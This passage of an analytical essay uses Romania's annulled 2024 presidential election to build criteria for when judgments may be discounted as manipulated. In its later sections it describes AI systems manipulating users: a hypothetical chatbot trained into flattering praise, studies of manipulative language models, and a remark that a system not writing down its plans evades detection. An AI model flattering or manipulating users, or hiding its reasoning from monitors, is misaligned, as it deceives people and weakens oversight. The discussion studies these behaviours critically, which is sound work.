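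The court ordered a new election with fresh nominations. In March 2025 electoral officials refused to register Georgescu, and the court upheld their decision. George Simion, who led the nationalist party AUR and had Georgescu's support, won 41% in the first round on 4 May. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff on 18 May with 53.6%.

Georgescu took the annulment to the European Court of Human Rights and lost. The judges held that the European Convention's right to free elections covers legislatures and did not extend to this presidency, so they never considered whether the annulment was justified.

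### What the judges thought had happened to voters

The Romanian constitution requires that people vote freely. In its annulment ruling, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), the Constitutional Court of Romania reasoned that voters must be free to form an opinion, which requires correct information and protection from illegal and disproportionate influence. The court found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and abused social media algorithms, and that the material lacked the labels the law requires on election advertising. It concluded that the campaign had misinformed voters and distorted the expression of their will.

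The judges gave two further grounds. The first was that the candidate's exposure had reduced his rivals' exposure in direct proportion, making the contest unequal. The second was that he had declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence notes and, they thought, common knowledge about what campaigns cost.

The ruling treated the judgment of an entire electorate as exploited, but the judges did not identify a false statement that voters had believed or estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. They used "misinformation" mostly to mean concealing who was promoting the candidate and how. A voter who watched a video without knowing that the person in it had been paid lacked relevant information, but she may still have agreed with what the candidate stood for.

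The judges did not accuse anyone of falsifying ballots. In an English summary in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, Dobrescu (2025) at one point translates the charge as "vote rigging", but the Romanian phrase means manipulation of the vote, and the judges used it to describe influence on people before they voted.

### What the public could read

Most of the published detail came from the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). The service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Supporters received instructions through a Telegram channel on which videos to share, which hashtags and emojis to add, and how to alter clips so that TikTok would treat them as original. According to TikTok, a Romanian named Bogdan Peșchir had paid $381,000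 to users who promoted Georgescu in the month before the vote. A South African company had offered influencers €1,000 to distribute a video.

Other parts of the note are less damaging. TikTok had found 1,183 accounts that used one Georgescu hashtag in every video. Only 76 of them existed purely to promote him, and TikTok associated the rest with real people who had posted voluntarily. The service also reported that the accounts in the network did not share internet addresses. Shared addresses would have suggested bots, and the service took their absence as a sign of deliberate method. But thousands of unconnected supporters would also have had separate addresses, so their absence doesn't show whether the accounts belonged to a hidden network or to ordinary supporters.

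The evidence about Russia was thinner still. SpotMedia's *Analysis of declassified reports* says that only one of the five reports attributed a significant role to Russia. That report, the Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024), describes Russian methods across Europe and calls Romania a priority target, but does not mention Georgescu. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the documents prove no link between Georgescu's campaign and Russia. That is correct for the published text, though intelligence agencies often have reasons to withhold their best evidence.

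### What has come out since

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced the money behind one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The campaign used a hashtag that the intelligence service had associated with Georgescu. The party denied intending to promote him. If the report is right, Georgescu's opponents paid for some of the promotion that helped him, so evidence of payment did not by itself show who was behind the promotion.

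Prosecutors detained Peșchir in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters. Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026) reported in April 2026 that Georgescu was under investigation for complicity in an attempted coup, which prosecutors say the mercenary Horațiu Potra initiated. The alleged plot followed the annulment, so a conviction would not help explain why people voted for Georgescu in November.

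Officials say that the original suspicions have held up. After hearing an official account, the head of a parliamentary defence committee said that state and non-state actors had clearly interfered in favour of a candidate (Năstase, 2025, *Parliament/CSAT 2024 activity report analysed in defence committees*). In November 2026, the president's office conceded that the court's evidence had been incomplete because there had been too little time to verify it thoroughly, but said that later checks had confirmed it (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*).

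Nobody outside the government can easily assess those checks. Adevărul's second-anniversary analysis, *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026), notes that Romania still has no full official account of who intervened, how and on what scale. Even if one appears and supports the court, it will not show that the judges had good enough evidence when they ruled.

### The arguments for and against the annulment

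The court's defenders can say it learned something important between its two rulings. Simina Tănăsescu, one of the nine judges and now the court's president, argued in her April 2026 interview that the judges could not have established the violation of voters' rights earlier. She thought the court had to examine the spectacular rise in popularity, alongside a declared budget of zero, shown in the declassified notes.

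Defenders can also point out that the judges discounted the votes but asked the same people to vote again, rather than awarding the presidency to Lasconi or anyone else. This fits Estlund's distinction between being right and being in charge. They can add that funding rules protect nobody if a campaign can hide its funding, win, and keep the result.

Critics reply that the runoff would have given voters a chance to reconsider. The notes became public on 4 December, four days before the scheduled vote, so anyone who had voted for Georgescu without knowing about the paid promotion could have learned of it and switched to Lasconi. This seems to me the best argument against the annulment, because the runoff would have tested the claim of manipulation on the voters themselves. But a runoff could not have helped a candidate whom the campaign had kept out of the top two.

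Lasconi condemned the annulment and still did two years later, according to Digi24's *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026). She had a personal stake because she lost her place in the runoff, but she did not want Georgescu to win. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called the episode a black stain on its history in an interview, *Fost președinte CCR* (Novacovici and Hera, 2026).

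In a report on what it calls a coup, AUR (2025) claimed that the judges acted in bad faith and annulled the election because those in power did not want the winner. That might be true, but like the judges' ruling about the voters, it explains an unwelcome decision by a hidden influence. To support the claim, AUR would need evidence that doesn't depend on disliking the outcome, such as proof that the court had ignored similar breaches by candidates it preferred.

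### The Venice Commission's conditions

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the Council on constitutional matters, to consider the general question of when a court may annul an election. On 27 January 2025 the Commission answered with its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts*.

Annulment must be a last resort, because voters need to trust that their vote is final. Candidates and officials should challenge breaches as they happen. Romanian officials tried to do this on 20 November, when the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of unlabelled Georgescu material. Two days later TikTok said it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the intelligence service found that people could still see such material on election day. This milder remedy had failed, which helps the court's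 case, although the runoff was still to come.

The threshold for annulment must be high. Clearly established facts must prove significant irregularities, and these must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. But the Commission thought it would be too strict to require proof that the irregularities changed the outcome, so it is enough that they may have. Romania and Norway appear to require that an effect be more likely than not, while German judges require a concrete and not entirely remote possibility. Austrian judges require even less. In 2016 they annulled a presidential runoff because officials had released early results to the media and mishandled postal votes, although nobody had shown deliberate fraud. Alexander Van der Bellen won both the annulled runoff and the rerun.

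A court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, takes on the burden of proof. It has to show what evidence it relied on and why it is convinced the outcome may have been different.

The Romanian judges could have tried this with the official count, in which Georgescu had 2,120,401 votes, Lasconi 1,772,500 and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, 1,769,760. Georgescu finished 350,641 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If the campaign had brought Georgescu people who would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to produce about one in six of his votes to put him in the runoff. But Lasconi beat Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes. If the campaign drew 2,741 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, Ciolacu would have taken her place without it.

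So the campaign quite plausibly changed the line-up, and the judges might have met the test if they had argued the point. But the test is easy to meet in a close race. Almost any breach by any candidate could have moved 2,741 votes, which is why the Commission also requires the irregularities to be serious.

The Commission also said that those affected must have a hearing, including in cases that a court opens itself, and that anyone who loses a mandate through an annulment should be able to submit evidence and arguments. The Romanian ruling cites the intelligence notes and the law, but records no submission from Georgescu or any other candidate. A hearing would have been useful because it was unclear who had paid for the promotion and why.

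Finally, the judges must state the violations and the evidence precisely, and may use classified intelligence only as context. Iohannis had declassified the notes, so the court technically met that condition. But the condition is meant to let others verify the evidence, and the court did badly on that. The public could read the agencies' conclusions but not the data behind them, and the president's office now says there was no time for thorough checks.

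The Commission declined to examine the Romanian ruling itself, but people on both sides claimed its support. Tănăsescu said it had backed the court's reasons, while Lasconi said, as Secunda TV reported, that it had confirmed the ruling was abusive. The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH made a claim similar to Lasconi's in *Venice Commission*, whose subtitle says the annulment violated several democratic standards. The critics are closer to the truth on the hearing and the reasoning, but the conditions allow either view of whether the breaches were serious enough.

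### What candidates say and who pays for it

The Commission separated two complaints about online campaigns that the Romanian judges had combined. One concerns the content of campaign messages. Campaigns exist to persuade, opponents often call each other's policies disinformation, and most political statements are value judgments that freedom of expression protects. Apart from extremes such as hate speech, the Commission found it "hard to see" how the form or content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election.

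The other complaint is about funding and transparency. Online and offline, campaigns must disclose who pays for them, respect limits on anonymous and foreign money, and label advertising. A serious enough breach can justify annulment. A judge can establish such a breach from bank transfers, contracts and missing labels, without deciding whether the candidate deserved to win.

It isn't always easy to tell whether online support is part of a candidate's campaign, because social media users generate much of the material themselves. The Commission warned that success online does not show that a candidate has broken any rule, and that judges must work out whether third-party support counts as part of his campaign. Georgescu's declaration of zero spending is false if he arranged Peșchir's payments or had to report them. If Peșchir acted alone, the breach may be his. The judges inferred a breach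 from the gap between the size of the campaign and the declared budget. That gap is a good reason to investigate the campaign, but it does not show whose money paid for it.

A charge based on content has no such limits. The Constitutional Court of Romania (2025) recorded a complaint that certain campaign slogans had manipulated the will of voters and distorted their votes. The complaint used much the same words as the court's own ruling. A similar complaint could be made against any campaign, since every campaign has slogans.

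### Why nobody can count the manipulated votes

Some irregularities can be counted. If officials find 500 double votes in a contest decided by 2,000 votes, the double votes did not change the winner. The Commission observed that breaches of campaign rules are harder to assess because their effect on votes "cannot easily be quantified", so it asked judges to be especially open about their method.

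In November 2026 the president's office maintained that the court did not need to quantify the effect, which it thought was evident because Georgescu had polled at 3% two weeks before the election and won 23%. Polls cited by the intelligence service do show him rising, from below 1% at the start of November to 6.2% between the 15th and the 20th and 10.6% on the 20th and 21st. But an effective and entirely legal campaign would produce the same curve, and so would polls that had missed his supporters all along. Treating the surprise as proof repeats the mistake of the New York court that found Robert Kaufmann's gratitude to his partner too exaggerated to be genuine.

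Researchers could do somewhat better by comparing districts where the paid videos reached many people with similar districts where they reached few, or by showing the videos to volunteers with and without a label naming the sponsor. In the first case, it would be hard to separate the effect of the videos from everything else that differs between districts. The second would measure the effect on volunteers after most Romanians had already heard of the scandal. Neither method could identify which of Georgescu's voters had acted on a false impression and which had simply liked him. Simion's 41% in the rerun suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist regardless of TikTok, but he was a different candidate, and some people may have voted for him out of anger at the annulment.

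### A new election without Georgescu

The fairest part of the court's remedy was returning the decision to voters, but the ban on Georgescu then limited their choice. When officials rejected his candidacy in March 2025, they relied partly on the annulment ruling, in which the judges had recorded no submission from him. No criminal court had convicted him. The Venice Commission noted that a conviction can make someone ineligible, but that in most of the countries it had surveyed in 2009, a candidate whose violations had led to an annulment could still stand in the repeat election.

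The finding that a campaign had manipulated voters was a reason to doubt their first choice and to ask them again with better information. But Georgescu was not on the ballot in May 2025, so the more than 2 million people who had chosen him could only vote for someone else or stay at home. There may be good reasons to bar a candidate who has conspired with a foreign state or planned a coup, and a criminal court can hear the evidence for either charge.

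## What a definition needs so that it cannot be used against mere disagreement

The Venice Commission's conditions apply to courts that annul elections. Anyone who thinks it is sometimes justified to call a judgment exploited needs similar conditions for ratings, opinions and everyday choices, where there is usually no court. Eight rules would meet much of this need. Each has drawbacks, and a determined person could get around most of them individually.

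### 1. The label must not depend on the verdict

An influence that counts as exploitation when it leads people to one conclusion must also count when it leads them to the opposite one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with language models, makes this easier by separating whether something is manipulation from whether it is morally wrong. A campaigner who frightens smokers into quitting and a salesman who frightens parents into buying a useless alarm may both be manipulating people, even if only the salesman is doing wrong.

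To check the rule, researchers can write two versions of a message that differ only in the side they favour, and randomly assign each assessor to read one. If 60 of 100 assessors call the message manipulative when it opposes a new motorway, and 35 of another 100 do when it supports one, the 25-point gap comes from the assessors' views about motorways. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similar gap when Americans rated nudges.

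Some messages can't be reversed fairly because the facts support only one side. Reversing an accurate report about a vaccine produces a false one, so researchers have to check factual claims separately and use reversal only to test the method of persuasion. The rule also applies to well-meaning campaigners, even when their cause is good.

Even if a definition must apply the same standard to both sides, someone who wants to dismiss their opponents could choose a neutral-looking standard that mostly excludes one side. For example, a ban on appeals to sacred authority would treat sermons for and against the death penalty alike, but would still mainly discount the judgments of religious people.

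### 2. There must be evidence of how the influence worked

Disagreement may prompt someone to look for exploitation, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The economist Douglas Bernheim gives the example of Norma, who must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, which she likes better than apples. If she looked inside, she would take the red one. An observer has grounds to set her choice aside because she misunderstood what she would get. But if Norma knows what is in the boxes and prefers the pears, an observer who prefers apples merely disagrees with her.

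Researchers can measure misunderstandings like Norma's. In *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2014) compared people's choices with those they would make if they properly understood their options. They used pairs of equivalent tasks, one framed simply and the other in a complicated way. A gap between the two answers points to confusion, and researchers can find it without deciding how much a person ought to save.

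People's verdicts alone are never enough to show that their judgment was exploited. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits very different accounts of what people want, including the absurd one that they systematically work against their own preferences. Someone who looks only at people's choices can always explain them by some combination of hidden values and hidden errors.

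Finding a manipulative technique in a message is not enough either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers had AI systems argue for one side or the other with participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants tended to move less towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Still, some of the frightening messages may have put people off.

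Rules for spotting manipulation vary in how much they depend on the assessor's own opinion. *CogManip* (2026) lists rules for 15 manipulation strategies. Its rule for fabrication covers an AI that presents specific false data without solid evidence, which an outsider can check. Its rule for "doubling down" covers an AI that plans not to compromise when a user challenges it and won't acknowledge the limits of its position. An assessor could apply that rule to a system that was right to hold its ground. Both rules rely on the AI's written reasoning, so a system that didn't write down its plans would be harder to catch.

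The best evidence comes from comparing people who received an input with similar people who did not. Suppose 40 of 100 people approve of an answer containing a trick, and 30 of 100 approve of the same answer without it. If the trick put nobody off, about 10 of the 40 approvals, or 25%, depended on it. The experiment can't show which 10. It is also expensive, and impossible for a past election or a dead person's will.

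### 3. The diagnoser must state in advance what would refute the diagnosis

Bernheim warns of a circular argument in his own field. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with someone's true preferences, then infer those preferences from choices that are not mistakes, so no observation could disprove the theory.

A dated prediction prevents the definition from being used against mere disagreement. A developer who suspects that raters fall for padding could write: "If raters who have seen the padding pointed out still choose the longer answer as often as before, we will count their votes." Outsiders can then compare the prediction with the result. A rater's denial of having been fooled can't by itself count as confirmation. If the developer expects fooled raters to deny it in a particular way, the developer has to describe that way in the prediction.

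Publishing the test shows manipulators what to avoid. Whoever makes the diagnosis can instead file the test with an independent body and publish it afterwards, although people who don't trust that body will have to wait until then to check it.

The easiest way around the rule is to name refuting evidence that is almost never available, such as a sworn statement from every voter. The diagnoser should therefore try the test on people nobody suspects of having been manipulated. If 90% of them also fail it, failing is only weak evidence of manipulation.

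### 4. The burden of proof lies on whoever discounts

Whoever claims that a person's judgment was exploited should have to prove it. The person should not have to prove that her opinion is her own, just as the Mental Capacity Act presumes that an adult can decide. An outsider can check whether this rule was followed by looking at cases where the evidence was inconclusive. If those judgments were still given less weight, the burden of proof was wrongly placed on the people who made them.

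An impression that something is manipulative isn't enough to show that it is in a single case. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), people read pairs of AI responses and chose the more manipulative one. The majority's choice matched an AI judge's on 84.3% of the questions without ties. Chance agreement would have been 77.4%, given how often the majority and the judge each picked each kind of response. So people's answers contained some information about particular responses, but not much. A simulation of raters with no shared view of individual items reproduced the overall voting pattern.

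Requiring evidence of exploitation before discounting a judgment lets many exploited judgments stand, and the most skilful manipulators benefit most because they leave the least evidence. The requirement also favours whoever keeps the records. Users who suspect that a company trained a chatbot to flatter them can't see the training data, while the company can search its logs for reasons to discount their judgments. People should therefore need evidence to discount a judgment but not to investigate one, and companies should have to open relevant records to investigators.

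A company may also call the same removals quality control instead of using the word "exploited", so the rule has to cover anything that reduces the weight of people's verdicts because of what supposedly influenced them.

### 5. Remedies start with the mildest

The mildest remedy is to tell people what influenced them and let them decide what to do about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language models. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduced guidance on the practices that the EU's AI Act bans. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines say that visibly labelling deepfakes reduces the risk of deception, and that appealing to reason and emotion is lawful persuasion if the system explains its objectives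 and how it works.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, warns that if we define manipulation as hidden influence, then exposing it ends it by definition, and victims become responsible for spotting it. But manipulation can continue after people recognize it, as when a company makes a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up even though they know what it is doing.

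The next remedy is to remove the trick, give people more time, show them the other side's case, and ask them again. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) describes the aim well. It concerns the judgment a person reaches after examining arguments and counterarguments, and does not require that judgment to fit any outside standard.

Whoever arranges the better conditions may also influence the answers people give under them. Bernheim (2015) noted that financial education might change people's behaviour through indoctrination, deference to authority or social pressure, leading them to act against what they would prefer if they understood the consequences. A control group that answers again under the old conditions would show how many people change their minds anyway. Someone who calls a judgment exploited could also keep asking until they get the answer they want, so they should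 fix the number of rounds beforehand and ask both sides again.

If people can't answer again, an analyst can give their verdicts less weight. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) similarly treats manipulativeness as a matter of degree, which depends on how likely a targeted and hidden influence is to exploit someone's vulnerabilities. In the example of the trick answer, each of the 40 approvals had a 25% chance of depending on the trick, so the analyst could count each as three quarters of a vote. The discount is small for each person, but it removes 10 votes in total, as many as deleting 10 people's approvals would, so the other rules apply to it in full.

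An analyst should override a person's answer only as a last resort, and sometimes it is better to leave conflicting answers unresolved. If a person would pay $3 for something under one fair description and $5 under another, Bernheim concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. An analyst who reports that range doesn't have to call either answer a mistake.

### 6. The people concerned are told and can appeal

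People should be told when their judgment has been discounted as exploited, and why, and should be able to appeal to a reviewer who gains nothing from the outcome. Outsiders can check who appoints and pays the reviewers, and how often the reviewers reverse a diagnosis. If reviewers have heard 1,000 appeals and upheld every diagnosis, either the diagnoser is extraordinarily careful or the reviewers are not properly examining the appeals.

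A developer that discounts 1% of a million ratings would have to explain 10,000 decisions. Reviewers could examine a random 200 and, if they reversed many, restore all 10,000 ratings. Notifying raters would also tell the owners of fake accounts which ones the developer had caught. With a secret ballot, nobody can notify the individual voters, but a court can still hear from candidates and groups that represent them.

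An appeal does little to protect someone whose judgment has been called exploited if she has to prove that nothing manipulated her, or if all the reviewers share the outlook of the person who made the claim. Including reviewers who hold her view would help with the second problem, although they would also have a stake in the outcome.

### 7. The unfiltered result is published

Anyone who discounts verdicts should publish the result before and after discounting, and the share of verdicts discounted for each viewpoint. Readers can then see whether discounting changed the winner. Unequal shares don't prove bias, as the filtering example showed, so reviewers should also check a sample of the discounted verdicts without seeing which side each person took.

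Publishing a result draws attention to it even though it may be the work of manipulators, and in a small group it may reveal how individuals voted. A developer could also filter earlier, for example by turning away raters with unwelcome views during recruitment. The published count would not show this, so the developer should report how many people it screened out and why.

### 8. The diagnoser's own verdict faces the same test

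Many economists treat people's long-term plans as their real preferences and their wish to enjoy themselves now as an error. Bernheim objects that many cultures value living in the moment, and wonders whether these economists are just "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them." The inconsistency between people's plans and their later choices doesn't show which is the error, since people might equally be overthinking their plans.

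The check is to give assessors everyone's verdicts without names, including those of the diagnoser and the diagnoser's allies, and count how many fail. Somebody else should run it, because people find little bias when they search their own minds. This takes more work, and people accused of having been exploited could abuse it by replying that the accuser was exploited too. That reply needs evidence, just as the original charge does. The assessors need examining too, although assessors who disagree with one another are less likely to share a blind spot.

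### How sure someone must be before overriding

The strength of evidence needed to override a verdict depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Call the probability that the verdict was exploited p. Overriding a sound verdict costs W, and leaving an exploited one in place costs L. If a correct decision costs nothing, overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, because the verdict is sound with probability 1 − p. Leaving it has an expected cost of p × L. Overriding is better when

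p × L > (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to p > W / (W + L).

If a wrongful override is four times as bad as a missed exploit, so that W = 4 and L = 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If W = 1 and L = 4, it is 20%. The second case may apply when a bank delays an elderly customer's payment for a day because it suspects that a fraudster persuaded her to send him her savings. She can send the money the next day if the bank is wrong, but she may never get it back if the bank is right and does nothing.

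The formula assumes that whoever overrides an exploited verdict will replace it with the right one, which is optimistic when the answer can't be checked. If the replacement is better only half the time, overriding prevents only half of L on average, and the threshold becomes W / (W + L/2). With W = 4 and L = 1, it rises from 80% to about 89%.

L can also be smaller than it looks. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) finds that doctors' errors about the probability of illness do not by themselves make patients worse off. A doctor who treats anyone with more than a 50% chance of a disease, and mistakes a 90% chance for 60%, still gives the right treatment. A trick may likewise lead a person to the verdict she would have reached anyway, so L should be an average that includes such cases.

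Asking again needs much weaker evidence because it does far less damage to a sound verdict. Suppose, with W = 4 and L = 1, that asking again costs 0.1 and repairs half of the exploited verdicts. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of exploitation | Leave the verdict | Ask again | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| 82% | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
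| 90% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Asking again is better than leaving the verdict once the probability passes 20%. It remains better than overriding until about 87%, so someone who can ask again needs stronger evidence to override than someone who can't.

These figures assume that asking again never spoils a sound verdict. If pressure from the questioner spoils one sound verdict in 20, and each spoiled verdict does as much harm as a wrongful override, the probability needed to justify asking again rises from 20% to about 43%. That is a good reason to ask neutrally and to keep people with power over the respondent out of the room.

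Whoever chooses the costs W and L can produce almost any threshold. A diagnoser who declares a missed exploit nine times as bad as a wrongful override needs to be only 10% certain of an exploit to override a judgment. The diagnoser therefore shouldn't choose the costs alone, and nobody should choose them after learning which side would lose votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on its standards, which could include these costs. People may still disagree about who has a stake, but they can argue about that before a particular verdict is in dispute.

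When a decision mainly affects one person, she can decide for herself how to weigh the downsides. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines the goals for them. For example, a user could ask a chatbot to question any large purchase she discusses late at night. Nobody can give this consent on behalf of other voters or raters.

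### A sample definition

It is easy to write a definition that catches every exploit. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes a broad one that needs no intent on the manipulator's part, and concedes that it may be too wide-ranging, since it seems to include jokes that briefly mislead the listener and stories that play on emotions. A narrower definition might run as follows. An input is adversarial for a given question if all four of these conditions hold:

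1. Selection: a person, or a process such as training, chose the input for its effect on people's verdicts and would have chosen it whether or not it gave them a reason for the verdict.
2. Symmetry: the input has a feature that pushes people towards whichever verdict it accompanies, and assessors can describe the feature without saying which verdict is right.
3. Effect: similar people who receive the input without that feature give the verdict less often.
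4. Exposure: people who learn about the feature and have time to reconsider also give the verdict less often.

Anyone who diagnoses exploitation must name the feature and the comparison before seeing how people answered, and must apply the same test to inputs that favour their own side. If any condition fails, or the evidence for it is missing, the verdicts count in full. Neither a verdict nor a person's denial is evidence for any of the conditions. The rules about remedies, appeals and publication then govern what anyone may do with the diagnosis.

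The selection condition adapts Klenk's account, which defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. This covers cases where nobody intends to trick anyone. For example, a shop may let software test several versions of a web page and keep whichever sells most, without knowing or caring that this version works by confusing customers.

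### Trying the definition on three cases

A company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and it learns to open by praising the user's moral insight. In a hypothetical experiment on a contested question, 70% of users approve of the reply with the praise and 50% approve of it without. Among users who learn that everyone gets the same praise, 52% approve. Training selected the praise for its effect, the chatbot gives it to both sides, and approval drops when researchers remove or expose it. All four conditions hold, so the praise is a clear exploit, and researchers can identify it without answering the moral question. Even so, only about 20 of every 70 approvals, or 29%, depended on the praise. The company has reason to stop rewarding the praise and perhaps to ask users again, but 29% is too low to justify overriding any particular user if the threshold is 80%.

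Suppose a woman becomes a pacifist after a year of conversations with a friend, and her brother, an army officer, says the friend brainwashed her. The effect condition probably holds, because most people like her without such a friend don't become pacifists. But the selection condition fails, because the friend used the arguments that had convinced him, and dropped one when she showed him it was wrong. She also listened to her brother's theory, thought about it for a month and remained a pacifist, which counts against the exposure condition being met. So the brother's charge amounts to a disagreement about war. He would have a stronger case if the friend had worked from a script that some group had tested on potential recruits.

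The hard case comes from *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023). Anna, who is firmly and sincerely pro-choice, gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for her view. She leaves out some facts she knows about fetal development that would make him wary of her position, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and considers it wrong. A practice passes his "sunlight test" if it would still work when the other person understood and agreed to it, and Anna's would not.

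The definition gives no clear answer in Anna's case. Her method is symmetrical, since a pro-life speaker could also leave out inconvenient facts, and researchers could measure how much difference the missing facts make. But she chose her arguments partly because she thinks they are good reasons, and chose the omission for its effect, so it is unclear whether the selection condition holds. The exposure condition is also hard to test, because telling Bob what Anna left out gives him new evidence, which may itself change his mind.

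Breakey's solution is to judge omissions by what the audience could expect. People expect salespeople and politicians to present one side, and jurors know that courts withhold some information, so omissions in those settings are not rational manipulation. Lack of time can also excuse an omission, although this excuse is weaker in a long conversation. The definition therefore needs a clause saying that omissions count as manipulation only if the audience had no good reason to expect a one-sided account. That would probably cover a chatbot that presents itself as impartial and has plenty of time. It would also create disputes about what people should have expected.

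Whatever we call Anna's omission, the remedy is to show Bob the facts she left out and ask him again. Nothing in the case justifies recording him as pro-life.

### How much room other definitions leave for dismissal

Other definitions of an exploited judgment pick out a single test, and some leave the diagnoser much more freedom than others:

- **Reflective endorsement.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. A definition on these lines leaves little room for dismissal if people actually reconsider and have the last word, but a great deal if the diagnoser predicts what they would endorse, as Khader's programme staff could. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises a further difficulty, which is whose perspective should count when the influence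 has changed the person's preferences.
- **Sensitivity to framing.** This leaves the least room, because a person's two answers to the same question reveal the inconsistency without anyone else's opinion of them. The diagnoser can still argue about which wordings are equivalent and which answer to keep, and the test misses anything that fools people under every wording.
- **How the input was selected.** The evidence concerns the sender, so it is hard to aim at one opinion on purpose. But people choose nearly all advertisements and campaign slogans for their effect, so without evidence that the input changed anything, this test would let a diagnoser discount almost any voter or customer.
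- **What a competent critic could expose.** This leaves the most room if the diagnoser decides who is competent and only has to claim that such a critic could change people's minds. It leaves much less if critics chosen by both sides have to make their case to the people concerned, who then answer again.
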